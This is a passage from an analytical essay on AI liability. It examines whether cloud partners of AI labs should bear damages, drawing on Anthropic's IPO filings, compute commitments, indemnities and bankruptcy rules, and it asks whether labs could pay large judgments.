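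They warn that if courts always made affiliated taxi companies pay for each other's accidents, a company with a single cab would be cheaper to run, and the industry would break up into firms too small to pay victims. Labs might similarly turn to backers with less to lose. That depends on how easily they could replace a cloud partner, and few firms can supply computing on the scale the leading labs need.

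### Control over the model, and the cost to innovation

The lab trains the model, tests it and decides when to release it, so it can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Economists call such a party the cheapest cost avoider and generally want it to bear the liability. Trout sees growing agreement among scholars that developers fit this description better than users do. Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, thinks that for bad financial or legal advice, the cheapest cost avoider may be either the developer or the adviser.

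These comparisons are between labs and the people who use their models, so they offer little evidence about cloud partners. A partner could insist on seeing test results before reselling a model. The lab's control over the model is a good reason to sue the lab first, but it does not determine who should pay once the lab's money has run out.

Some opponents of wider liability are more worried about losing useful technology. The policy writer Dean Ball made their case in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2025. He observes that many successful American technologies have had some protection from lawsuits, including Covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone towers and social media. Software has also mostly escaped liability, because its makers disclaim responsibility in the contracts users accept and courts have struggled to say what a careful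 programmer would do. Ball credits software with much of America's economic growth over two decades and fears that lawsuits could end that growth.

His examples show that limits on liability often accompany innovation, but not that one caused the other. The car spread without any such waiver. For his argument to apply to the partnerships, he would also have to show that holding investors liable, and not just labs, would prevent worthwhile investment. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, supports the general worry, preferring negligence to stricter rules for general-purpose AI models partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to others.

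Ball himself suggests a change. AI companies and their business customers could divide the risks by contract in return for a shield against tort claims, and the contracts could include compensation for outsiders. A reader replied that this misses the central question, which is what a careless developer owes an injured stranger with whom it has no contract. The objection is a good one, since the stranger would depend on terms that two other parties had negotiated. Ball also says that his scheme would not suit catastrophes, and that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent them, because managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme risks.

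### Disasters beyond anybody's means

The other reason to doubt that the partnerships matter much is that a cloud partner with $500 billion of assets could not pay for a disaster that did $16 trillion of damage either. Friedman makes the same point about single AI companies, and he blames slow regulators as well as thin capital and competition. Regulators know less about the technology than the companies do and may finish a rule after the models it was meant for are out of date.

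The point is hard to dispute as far as compensation goes, since a lab with $20 billion and a partner with $500 billion could together pay about 3 percent of the $16 trillion. But the partner's assets could still affect spending on care. On the same made-up curve as before, a lab with $20 billion to lose spends $184 million on care and runs a 0.25 percent risk. If the lab and its partner were one company with $520 billion to lose, it would spend about $347 million, and the risk would fall to roughly 0.01 percent. That risk is still about thirty times the efficient level, but expected harm would drop from $40 billion to about $1.5 billion.

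So a company that is far too poor to pay for a catastrophe can still take much more care than a poorer one. To show that the partnership structure is secondary, one has to show that the people in charge would not respond to having more to lose, not just that the damages would exceed everybody's assets.

### Racing, spillovers and overconfidence

Trout tries to show something close to this. Trout first asks whether the companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that insurers would cover. Trout then supposes that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently.

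Trout thinks the race for customers matters more. In March 2025 investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, about 75 times its revenue for the previous year, which makes sense only if they expected it to win a large share of an enormous market. Labs put off research on rare catastrophes because, unlike research that makes a product more reliable, it mostly doesn't help them win. As evidence, Trout cites reports that leading labs rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on the control of future superhuman systems. In a survey, 70 percent of machine learning experts said that safety research deserved more priority. This is reasonable evidence that labs neglect safety, but it doesn't show whether the cause is the race for customers or thin capital, because either could lead to the same neglect.

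Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every lab might prefer to slow down but none can trust the others to do the same. Musk has said he dragged his feet on AI until he decided it would happen with or without him.

Spillovers add to the problem because a lab that pays for basic safety research bears the whole cost, while its rivals can often copy the results. The lab will therefore do less of this research than would be best for everybody, even if it has plenty of money. Making its investors liable would not stop the copying, although it would make the research more valuable to the lab.

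Overconfidence is another problem. Trout suspects that the lab willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is the one that most underestimates the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. People who misjudge a common risk soon find out, but catastrophes are too rare for people to learn much from experience. If a founder believes the chance of disaster is practically zero, it makes little difference whether one would cost the company $20 billion or $500 billion.

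Trout ranks the causes more by judgement than by measurement, without estimating how much each one reduces care. A test at $20 billion can't show what happens at $100 billion or $16 trillion. Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the article recommends a form of compulsory insurance, though the company did not fund the research. The thought experiment about cash concerns the founders of labs. Amazon's managers did not found Anthropic and might take a large liability more seriously. Trout does say that older companies handle rare disasters better, but mainly in industries that have already had some.

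The partnerships also affect these causes. A cloud partner's money and computers let a lab race faster than it could alone, but they may also make it less desperate. Evans and Gilpatric found that a company that mainly fears going bankrupt from poor sales takes even less care than the simple model predicts, whereas one that mainly fears damages may take more care than is efficient. A rich backer makes bankruptcy from poor sales less likely, but a large compute commitment makes it more likely, because the lab must earn enough to pay for computers it may not need.

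### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the disagreement is about whether the partners make their money mainly from computing and resale or from their shares in the labs, and whether they can influence when a lab releases its models. The contracts should show this, and the answers may differ among Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

The labs' ability to pay matters just as much. A lab that could raise $100 billion after a disaster would not be judgment-proof for harm of that size, and who owned it would matter much less. But even a lab with a high share price might be unable to raise the money, because new investors might stay away after a disaster.

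The two sides also disagree about how far current law reaches. If courts will make a cloud partner pay for its own negligence, as the Adams estate hopes in its case against Microsoft, some of the partner's other wealth is already at risk. A partner that expects to win such cases has much less reason to worry about liability.

Finally, the calculations of care all assume that companies with less to lose are less careful. Trout accepts that the evidence for this is strong for environmental accidents, but doubts that it explains much about the largest AI developers. If having little capital has made companies careless even in industries with fierce competition and confident managers, then competition and confidence are poor reasons to ignore the effect of capital in AI.

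## What cloud companies gain and control under the deals

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and had to describe its dealings with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Before that, outsiders mostly had to guess how a cloud partner made money from a lab and what it could do if it thought the lab was being reckless. The public knows OpenAI's terms with Microsoft mostly from the two companies' announcements, which are shorter and vaguer than Anthropic's filing.

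### What the three cloud companies have in Anthropic

Anthropic's final prospectus put Amazon's holding at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, slightly below the earlier projections, as Lichtenberg reported. Those figures excluded 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that the banks had bought them all, which lowers Amazon's holding to about 14.4 percent and Google's to about 13.2 percent.

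Amazon's financial interest in Anthropic is larger than its current shareholding because it also holds convertible notes. If it converted them all into shares, it would own 23.6 percent of the company. At the offering price of $83 a share, its holding would then be worth about $289 billion instead of $161 billion. The notes convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 percent. Amazon can waive that limit, but chose not to for the offering.

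Anthropic has also committed to buy compute from all three companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculated the annual minimums from an amended filing of November 2.

| Cloud partner | Holding in Anthropic | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.4%, worth $147 billion | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
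| Amazon | 14.6%, worth $161 billion, plus notes | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | Agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion; bought more in November 2026 | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these sums whether or not it uses the computers. If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must generally pay the difference. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic can leave any of the three contracts only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also drop capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

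Anthropic's own customers have much more freedom, and many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. Across all suppliers, about $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, or nearly $6 billion a month. If the company held back a model for three months of extra safety tests, it would still owe most of that money.

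The shares matter more to Amazon than the rent. If Amazon kept 40 cents of every dollar of rent as profit, a generous guess, the minimum commitment would earn it $44 billion over ten years, less than a sixth of what its shares and notes were worth at the offering. The two are closer for Google. At the same margin, Google would earn about $49 billion on its minimum commitment, and Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on capacity that uses Google's chips, some of it from other suppliers. Microsoft has invested much less, so it probably depends more on rent and resale than the others.

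This favours the view that the partners already have a lot to lose, at least for Amazon and Google.

### Following one dollar

A cloud partner gets paid at several points when a business buys access to Claude. If the business buys through Amazon's marketplace, for example, Amazon bills the customer, deducts a fee from the payment and passes on the rest.

The fee seems large. Marketplace sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). That comes to about $7.8 billion out of $16.3 billion. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's fees to these sellers rose by $2.7 billion in the same half-year, so the total was at least that much. If all the fees were for marketplace sales, the three clouds kept about 35 cents of each dollar on average. Amazon's rate could differ.

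Anthropic also pays Amazon for computing. By Zinner's account, Anthropic spent about 55 percent of its revenue on computing in that half-year. If Amazon supplied a quarter of the computing behind this customer's dollar, it would receive another 14 cents. If it supplied all of it, it would receive another 55 cents, bringing its total to 90 cents of the dollar. These amounts are revenue rather than profit, because Amazon has to pay to build and run the machines.

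As a shareholder, Amazon has a claim on about a seventh of any remaining profit, which would be a cent or two at most. But investors value Anthropic for its growth. At the offering price, the company was worth a little over 16 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If that ratio held, a customer who spent that dollar every year would add about $16 to Anthropic's value, and about $2.40 of that would belong to Amazon.

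The fee and the rent stay with Amazon if Anthropic later causes a disaster and collapses, whereas the $2.40 disappears.

Resale's share of revenue has fallen recently. EconoTimes puts the marketplace share at 11 percent in 2023, 32 percent in 2024 and 47 percent in 2025, but 44 percent for the first nine months of 2026. It was 48 percent in the first half of 2026, so it must have dropped to about 40 percent in the third quarter. Even so, at that quarter's pace and the same 35 cents, the three clouds would collect more than $9 billion a year in fees.

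### Microsoft and OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The two companies announced that Microsoft would hold about 27 percent of the new corporation, a stake then worth about $135 billion. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. Microsoft also kept a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

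OpenAI also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports have put at 20 percent. Under the October terms, the payments would have ended once a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The companies revised the deal in April 2026, and the payments now run to 2030 regardless of what OpenAI builds, up to an undisclosed total. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can sell its products through other clouds.

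Two of these terms make Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI's long-term health than Amazon is on Anthropic's. A revenue share comes out of sales, so Microsoft collects it even while OpenAI is losing money. And the licence might outlast OpenAI itself, because American bankruptcy law generally lets the holder of a licence to software or trade secrets go on using them. If a disaster ruined OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its shares and a huge customer, but it could perhaps keep selling products built on the models. (It would then be running those models itself, which gives a later victim a more obvious reason to sue it.)

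The big cloud companies have also divided their investments among several AI developers. Microsoft owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, Google has its own Gemini models and a stake in Anthropic, and Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. A cloud company with several labs to choose from can more easily replace one that fails, although it would still lose its investment in that lab.

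### Chips that belong to somebody else

The chips a lab uses may belong to neither the lab nor its cloud partner. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported on a $20 billion financing for xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, which has since become part of SpaceX. Investors set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists for a single transaction. It was to raise about $7.5 billion from shareholders and borrow up to $12.5 billion, use the money to buy Nvidia processors, and lease them to xAI for five years. Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion in the vehicle.

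The loans are secured on the chips, so if xAI stopped paying, the lenders could take the chips and rent them to another lab. A victim who won a judgment against xAI could not seize them, because they belong to the vehicle, and could not easily sue the vehicle, because it only owned the chips. Trout's suggestion that xAI might be better able to pay damages because it owns its chips would not apply to these.

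When a lab sells its chips to a vehicle and leases them back, victims lose out if the lab spends the proceeds, because a lab that had kept the chips could still sell them to pay damages. If the lab sells $10 billion of chips and keeps the $10 billion in the bank, a court can reach as much as before. For the lab with $20 billion of assets, selling half of them and spending the proceeds doubles the chance of disaster, just as borrowing $10 billion against them did in the earlier example.

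Anthropic rents on a far larger scale. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while the leases it had signed but not yet begun at the end of June totaled about $321.4 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic partly resembles LoPucki's hypothetical Exxon, which leased everything it used, but Anthropic also holds a great deal of cash.

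The chip company Broadcom is one of Anthropic's biggest lessors, with $161.2 billion of equipment leases, and has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to pay the rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom rent each quarter, and Anthropic can give Broadcom a note for the amount instead of paying cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement, and the interest is added to the debt. At 9 percent, every $1 billion of postponed rent would become about $1.56 billion of debt after five years. According to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*, Anthropic warned investors that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest.

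### What a partner can do about safety

Amazon and Google have no vote at Anthropic except where the law requires one, so they mostly lack the tool a shareholder worried about safety would normally use first. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the general vote, but that doesn't let them choose most of the board either. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the directors.

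The general vote fills three of the seven seats, and the trust fills the other four (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). So the founders can decide three seats, and no cloud partner can decide any. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees join them. Either way, a dispute over releasing a model would be settled without Amazon's or Google's votes.

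Promised money may also give the cloud companies influence over Anthropic. Google has agreed to provide another $10 billion on request, and Amazon up to $15 billion in steps of $5 billion. Google's money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous year, and Amazon's on milestones for computing capacity. So far as the published terms show, neither depends on passing a safety test. If these conditions influence Anthropic at all, they probably encourage it to sell more and build faster. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't prove a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

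The most drastic step a cloud company could take is to cut off a lab's access to its computers. SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which rents capacity to Anthropic and competes with it, has a clear right to do this, because either side can cancel for any reason on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. By then, Anthropic expects to be paying about $3.1 billion a month. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed much longer contracts. Cloud companies' standard terms usually let them suspend a customer who endangers security or breaks their usage rules, but a lab that spends $110 billion negotiates its own terms. Amazon and Google may also favour other customers when capacity is short, a risk that Anthropic mentions in its prospectus.

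A milder and more practical option would be for a partner to refuse to resell a model until it has seen the test results. It needs no vote for that, and losing a marketplace would hurt a lab that makes over 40 percent of its sales through cloud marketplaces. But according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic sells through all three clouds and signs contracts directly with the customers who buy there. This weakens the threat, because if Amazon refused a model, many customers could buy it from Google or from Anthropic itself, and Amazon would lose the fee. A reseller's other tool is its usage policies, which restrict what customers may do with a model but not how the lab trains it.

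Microsoft has had more say at OpenAI. It gained a non-voting observer's seat on the board after the crisis of November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Since the restructuring, OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has appointed the commercial company's directors. But OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure, and Microsoft used that to negotiate its stake, its licence and the Azure commitment. Most of the published terms were about money and technology, but under a safety term, Microsoft's rights to the most advanced models come with "appropriate safety guardrails".

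Microsoft and OpenAI also had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. This is much closer to real influence over safety than a shareholder's vote. Adams's estate has claimed in court that Microsoft approved a dangerous version of ChatGPT, and that claim depends on this kind of influence. But the New York Times reported in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India before the board reviewed it, which Microsoft first denied and then confirmed. So a partner with a formal safety role may skip the safety review when it wants the product quickly. One episode doesn't establish that partners usually make labs less careful, and other reviews may have worked without being reported.

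### What regulators found

In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff had used the agency's power to demand documents, which gave them access to contracts that the public hasn't seen. They found that the cloud companies had acquired significant equity, some rights to revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The labs also had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services.

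Later figures fit that last finding. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, which must spend at least six times that amount with Amazon.

The staff worried that the deals could make it hard for labs to switch suppliers, deprive other developers of chips and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. Anthropic has since told investors that the marketplaces give cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that the conflicts of interest are hard to foresee. Lina Khan, who led the commission when it opened the inquiry, told Axios in November 2026 that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had feared. These concerns are all about competition. Access to a lab's technical information could also help a cloud company spot a dangerous model, but the study did not examine whether any company used it that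 way.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has examined how much control cloud companies have over AI labs. The lowest degree of control recognised in British merger law is "material influence" over a company's policy. In September 2024 the authority closed its case on Amazon and Anthropic without ruling on Amazon's influence, because the deal was too small in the UK to qualify for review. In November it found that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not acquired actual control. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI on a lasting basis.

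These findings support treating the partnerships differently, because Microsoft could shape what OpenAI did while Google apparently had little influence over Anthropic. Since then, however, OpenAI has become freer to use other clouds, and Google has invested at least another $20 billion in Anthropic and secured its biggest disclosed cloud contract. A regulator might now decide either case differently. The difference between the partnerships would matter if a reform tied an investor's liability to its control, since such a rule might not cover Google or Amazon.

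### Who has promised to cover whose losses

The best-known indemnities in the AI business protect customers from copyright claims. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages, provided they had used the built-in filters. Google and Amazon made similar promises that autumn. Customers had good reason to want this protection. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover all of it, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026).

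A promise about copyright wouldn't help the dental wholesaler whose agent wiped a clinic's records. The wholesaler might have a claim against the cloud partner for a faulty service, but cloud contracts typically cap such claims. Amazon's standard customer agreement, for example, caps its liability at the amount the customer paid for the service over the previous 12 months. If the wholesaler paid $500 a month, it could recover at most $6,000 towards the clinic's $100,000. The cap doesn't bind the clinic, which could sue Amazon for the full amount if it can show that Amazon was at fault.

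Sellers reports from the prospectus that Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are limited only by its ability to pay. An indemnity for customers moves risk from the businesses that use Claude to the lab that built it, which is probably where most economists would want it, while one for a cloud partner moves risk from a richer company to Anthropic.

Suppose the hypothetical lab has agreed to indemnify its cloud partner. A court holds the partner responsible for 10 percent of some harm and the lab for the rest, with each owing only its own share. If the harm is $1 billion, the partner pays $100 million and the lab refunds it in full. The partner loses nothing, so the threat of being sued gives it no reason to insist that the lab take care. If the harm is $100 billion, the partner pays $10 billion and seeks a refund, but the lab has only $20 billion and already owes the victims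 $90 billion. If a bankruptcy court ranked the partner's and victims' claims equally, the lab would pay 20 cents on the dollar, so the partner would get back $2 billion and bear the other $8 billion.

An indemnity therefore weakens a partner's caution most for ordinary accidents, which the lab can afford to pay for, and much less for a catastrophe. But it would still reduce what victims of the catastrophe collect from the two companies, from $30 billion to $28 billion.

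Amazon is also protected by a right of set-off. When its notes fall due, it can choose to be repaid by deducting the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If those agreements include the marketplace, Amazon could keep customers' payments that it had collected for Anthropic. Bankruptcy courts generally respect set-off, so if Anthropic went bankrupt, Amazon could recover up to the notes' principal, which was $6.2 billion in October, while victims waited with the other creditors.

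### What remains secret

Anthropic has not made public whether it must reimburse Amazon or Google for damages, or whether either company could suspend its computing over a safety concern. Rijo's list of the 33 exhibits filed with Anthropic's October prospectus includes the financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom and a chip lease, but not the main cloud contracts or the marketplace agreements. Large parts of the commercial agreements that Anthropic did file are blacked out, including chip prices and the revenue targets tied to Google's funding.

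The partners disclose even less. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its suppliers and investors had filed in 2026. It found 18 relationships, but both sides named each other in only four. Alphabet, Google's parent company, referred to Anthropic as "a private company", and Microsoft didn't name it at all. A likely reason is that the contracts are small relative to the partners' revenue. One worth $16.5 billion a year is only about 4 percent of Alphabet's.

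Non-voting shares also reduce disclosure. A prospectus must identify the company's main shareholders and describe its dealings with them, but the rules define those shareholders by their votes. These requirements therefore don't cover Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of Anthropic.

OpenAI's shares don't trade publicly, so it has published less than Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft have not announced the percentage of revenue that Microsoft receives or the cap on the total. They also have not said whether Microsoft can still delay a model on safety grounds, or who would pay if a court held both companies liable for the same death.

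## Whether an AI lab could pay a large judgment

If a lab can pay for the harm it causes, its victims have little need to seek money from its cloud partner. In mid-2025, Trout assessed whether the leading developers could pay a $20 billion judgment, which is about the limit of commercial insurance. Some of those assessments are already out of date because the richest labs have since raised very large sums.

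### Trout's answers in 2025

Trout thought that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would survive easily. Each had assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The start-ups looked much less able to pay. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, Cohere's at about $100 million, Mistral's at about $30 million, and that of Imbue, a small American lab, at less than $10 million. None made a profit. Trout found it very plausible that a sudden $20 billion liability would bankrupt them all, except perhaps Anthropic, which might raise the money if its investors stayed confident.

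OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 and probably didn't have the cash to pay a $20 billion judgment. Investors had just valued it at $300 billion, so it might have been able to raise the money by selling them more shares. But they might have tried to sell their existing shares instead, and a rush of sellers could have pushed the company into bankruptcy.

xAI had hardly any revenue, but Trout still rated its chances above those of the other start-ups. Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, was backing it, and it had a supercomputer whose chips were worth roughly $4 billion, if xAI owned them. The argument about Musk is doubtful. Limited liability means that Musk would not owe xAI's damages, so victims would have to hope for a voluntary rescue. The chips would have covered only a fifth of the judgment.

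### The same test in late 2026

Anthropic could now comfortably pay a large judgment. By Sean's figures, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on September 30, 2026. Anthropic announced that in November it received about $91.6 billion from its public offering and about $26.0 billion from selling shares privately to Google, Microsoft and five chip companies. That makes about $249 billion, before subtracting fees and spending since September. A $20 billion judgment would take 8 percent of it.

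Anthropic is also close to covering its running costs. Its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, and its expenses included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its net loss for the first half of the year was much larger, at $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that most of this was a paper loss on notes that convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, Anthropic had to record a larger debt to the noteholders. By Mowshowitz's count, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in that half-year, and in October it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

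A lab with $249 billion could pay in full for the hypothetical disaster that does $100 billion of harm, so on the made-up curve from earlier, it would spend the efficient $265 million on care. For a $16 trillion disaster, it would spend about $311 million instead of the efficient $519 million, and the risk would be 64 times the efficient level.

*OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, The Decoder's summary of an October 2025 Financial Times report, put OpenAI's investor funds at roughly $60 billion and its insurance for emerging AI risks at only about $300 million. OpenAI may have spent some of that money since, but Amazon has agreed to invest up to $50 billion more. OpenAI could probably pay a $20 billion judgment today, but it is much less clear that it could pay $100 billion.

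xAI's owner, SpaceX, raised $85.7 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). That would cover the judgment four times over, but victims might not be able to reach it. If the AI business is a separate subsidiary, limited liability protects SpaceX.

The smaller labs still could not raise enough to pay a $20 billion judgment. Mistral raised 1.7 billion euros in September 2025 at a valuation of 11.7 billion euros, and Cohere raised $500 million a month earlier at a valuation of $6.8 billion. No investor would put $20 billion into a company worth less than that when the money would go to the plaintiffs. "Judgment-proof" therefore fairly describes Mistral and Cohere, but it no longer describes Anthropic for a judgment of this size.

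### What the copyright settlement shows

In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate websites. The settlement covered about 500,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic was using its own money for part of the payment. The company stayed in business and kept growing. At its third-quarter 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in $1.5 billion in revenue in about eight days.

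Anthropic's copyright settlement shows that a leading lab can absorb a judgment in the low billions. It is weaker evidence about whether a lab could pay for a catastrophe, partly because the plaintiffs could have asked for far more. American copyright law allows up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. For 500,000 books, that would come to $75 billion, much more than Anthropic had at the time.

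Plaintiffs have good reason to accept less from a defendant that can't pay everything, since winning in full would bankrupt it and leave them waiting for payment alongside its other creditors. Anthropic's settlement may have been small partly because its means were limited, but outsiders can't tell how much this influenced the authors who sued. They also risked losing, and a jury could have awarded as little as $750 a book.

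### Market value is not cash

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026). The lower figure of nearly $1.1 trillion leaves out shares that Anthropic may still have to issue, such as to employees and noteholders. The $1.5 trillion is six times Anthropic's cash, but a court can take only the cash to pay victims, not Amazon's shares in Anthropic.

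A company can turn some of its market value into cash by selling new shares. Suppose a disaster cut the value of Anthropic's existing shares from $1.1 trillion to $220 billion, after allowing for the damages. To raise $100 billion, the company would have to sell new investors about 31 percent of itself. Existing shareholders would dislike this, but it would be better for them than bankruptcy. The harder problem would be finding buyers, because nobody would know how many more victims would sue or whether the government would let the lab keep selling its models.

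The lab might also need the money quickly. A defendant that wants to appeal without paying first usually has to post a bond, which guarantees that the winner can collect if the appeal fails. In 1985 a Texas jury awarded the oil company Pennzoil $10.5 billion against its rival Texaco. Texaco had assets worth about three times the award but couldn't get a bond that size. It filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and later settled for $3 billion.

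Texas has since capped these bonds. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered, state courts generally require a bond of one and a half times the judgment when an insurer provides the bond. The bond would be $30 billion for the judgment in Trout's test and $150 billion for the hypothetical disaster.

### Money the lab has already promised

Anthropic raised most of its money to pay for computing. Its computing commitments came to about $895.4 billion in early November, or 3.6 times the $249 billion. Unlike ordinary debts, they give Anthropic the use of computers in return, and they stretch over about two decades. Some may never fall due, because $213.8 billion of the total covers deals that somebody can still terminate or that depend on conditions, such as whether the supplier can find financing or a site (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). Without those deals,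 the total is about $682 billion.

The roughly $70 billion due by September 2027 is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace, and little of that revenue is guaranteed. Kahn reported that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that in June it had contracts for about $10.8 billion in services it had not yet delivered.

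If Anthropic had to pay $100 billion in damages after a disaster and lost half its customers, it would have $149 billion left. It would take in about $34 billion a year and spend $70 billion a year on computing. The $36 billion gap would use up its money in about four years, even if it paid no salaries. Anthropic could therefore pay the victims in full and go bankrupt later. Managers who saw this coming might file for bankruptcy before paying the victims, who would then have to share the money with other creditors.

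Much of the money Anthropic can still borrow would not help victims. According to Rijo, Anthropic can't draw any of Broadcom's $42 billion rent loan in cash. Zinner points out that Google can postpone part of its promised financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, which a lab in the middle of a disaster might well do.

Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of unused credit at the end of September. Banks often write credit agreements so that a large unpaid judgment counts as a default, which lets the bank stop lending and demand its money back. They also often include a cross-default clause, which treats a default on a debt to someone else as a default to the bank. If Anthropic's agreement contains both clauses and it was slow to pay a judgment, it could lose the credit line when it needed the money.

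The victims also could not seize the chips that Anthropic, like xAI, leases from special-purpose vehicles. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (October 2026) described a new vehicle of this kind. Broadcom has promised to support the chips' resale value up to the amount of the senior loans, which the vehicle must repay first. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an older vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic had about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom had guaranteed $29 billion.

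Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that Broadcom and Google have agreed to absorb part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic, or the computing company Fluidstack, stops paying. These guarantees from richer companies make the loans cheaper. Accident victims have no chance to ask for a similar guarantee.

### Who gets paid in a bankruptcy

After secured lenders, American bankruptcy law gives priority to the costs of the bankruptcy, including whatever the company buys to keep operating, and then to certain wages and taxes. Accident victims usually share what remains with suppliers and other unsecured creditors.

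A lab with $130 billion of assets, about what Anthropic had before its public offering, could owe $100 billion to the victims of a disaster and $276.2 billion to its three cloud partners. The second figure is the total that Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If none of these debts were secured and the court accepted them all in full, the claims would total $376.2 billion and each creditor would recover about 34.6 percent of its claim. The victims would get $34.6 billion and the cloud partners $95.4 billion, although the lab's assets would have covered the victims' claims in full if it had owed nothing else.

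The cloud partners' real claims would be smaller. As Sean observes, Anthropic's payments fall due only as the clouds deliver capacity. If Anthropic failed in 2027, Amazon would not have to supply the computers it had promised for 2035. A supplier whose customer breaks a contract can normally claim only its loss, which is the price minus both what it saves by not doing the work and what it can earn from other customers. Bankruptcy law also caps a landlord's claim for future rent, generally at one to three years' worth, and this cap might apply to some data centre leases.

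The partners could point to the "take-or-pay" contracts that gas companies have long signed, which have minimum payments like Anthropic's. American courts have often treated those payments as part of the bargain, not as a penalty for breaking it, so the partners could argue that they are owed more than their actual loss. Their actual loss would also be large if the disaster frightened businesses away from AI altogether, because they might struggle to find anyone else to rent the computers.

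The victims' recovery depends heavily on how these arguments turn out.

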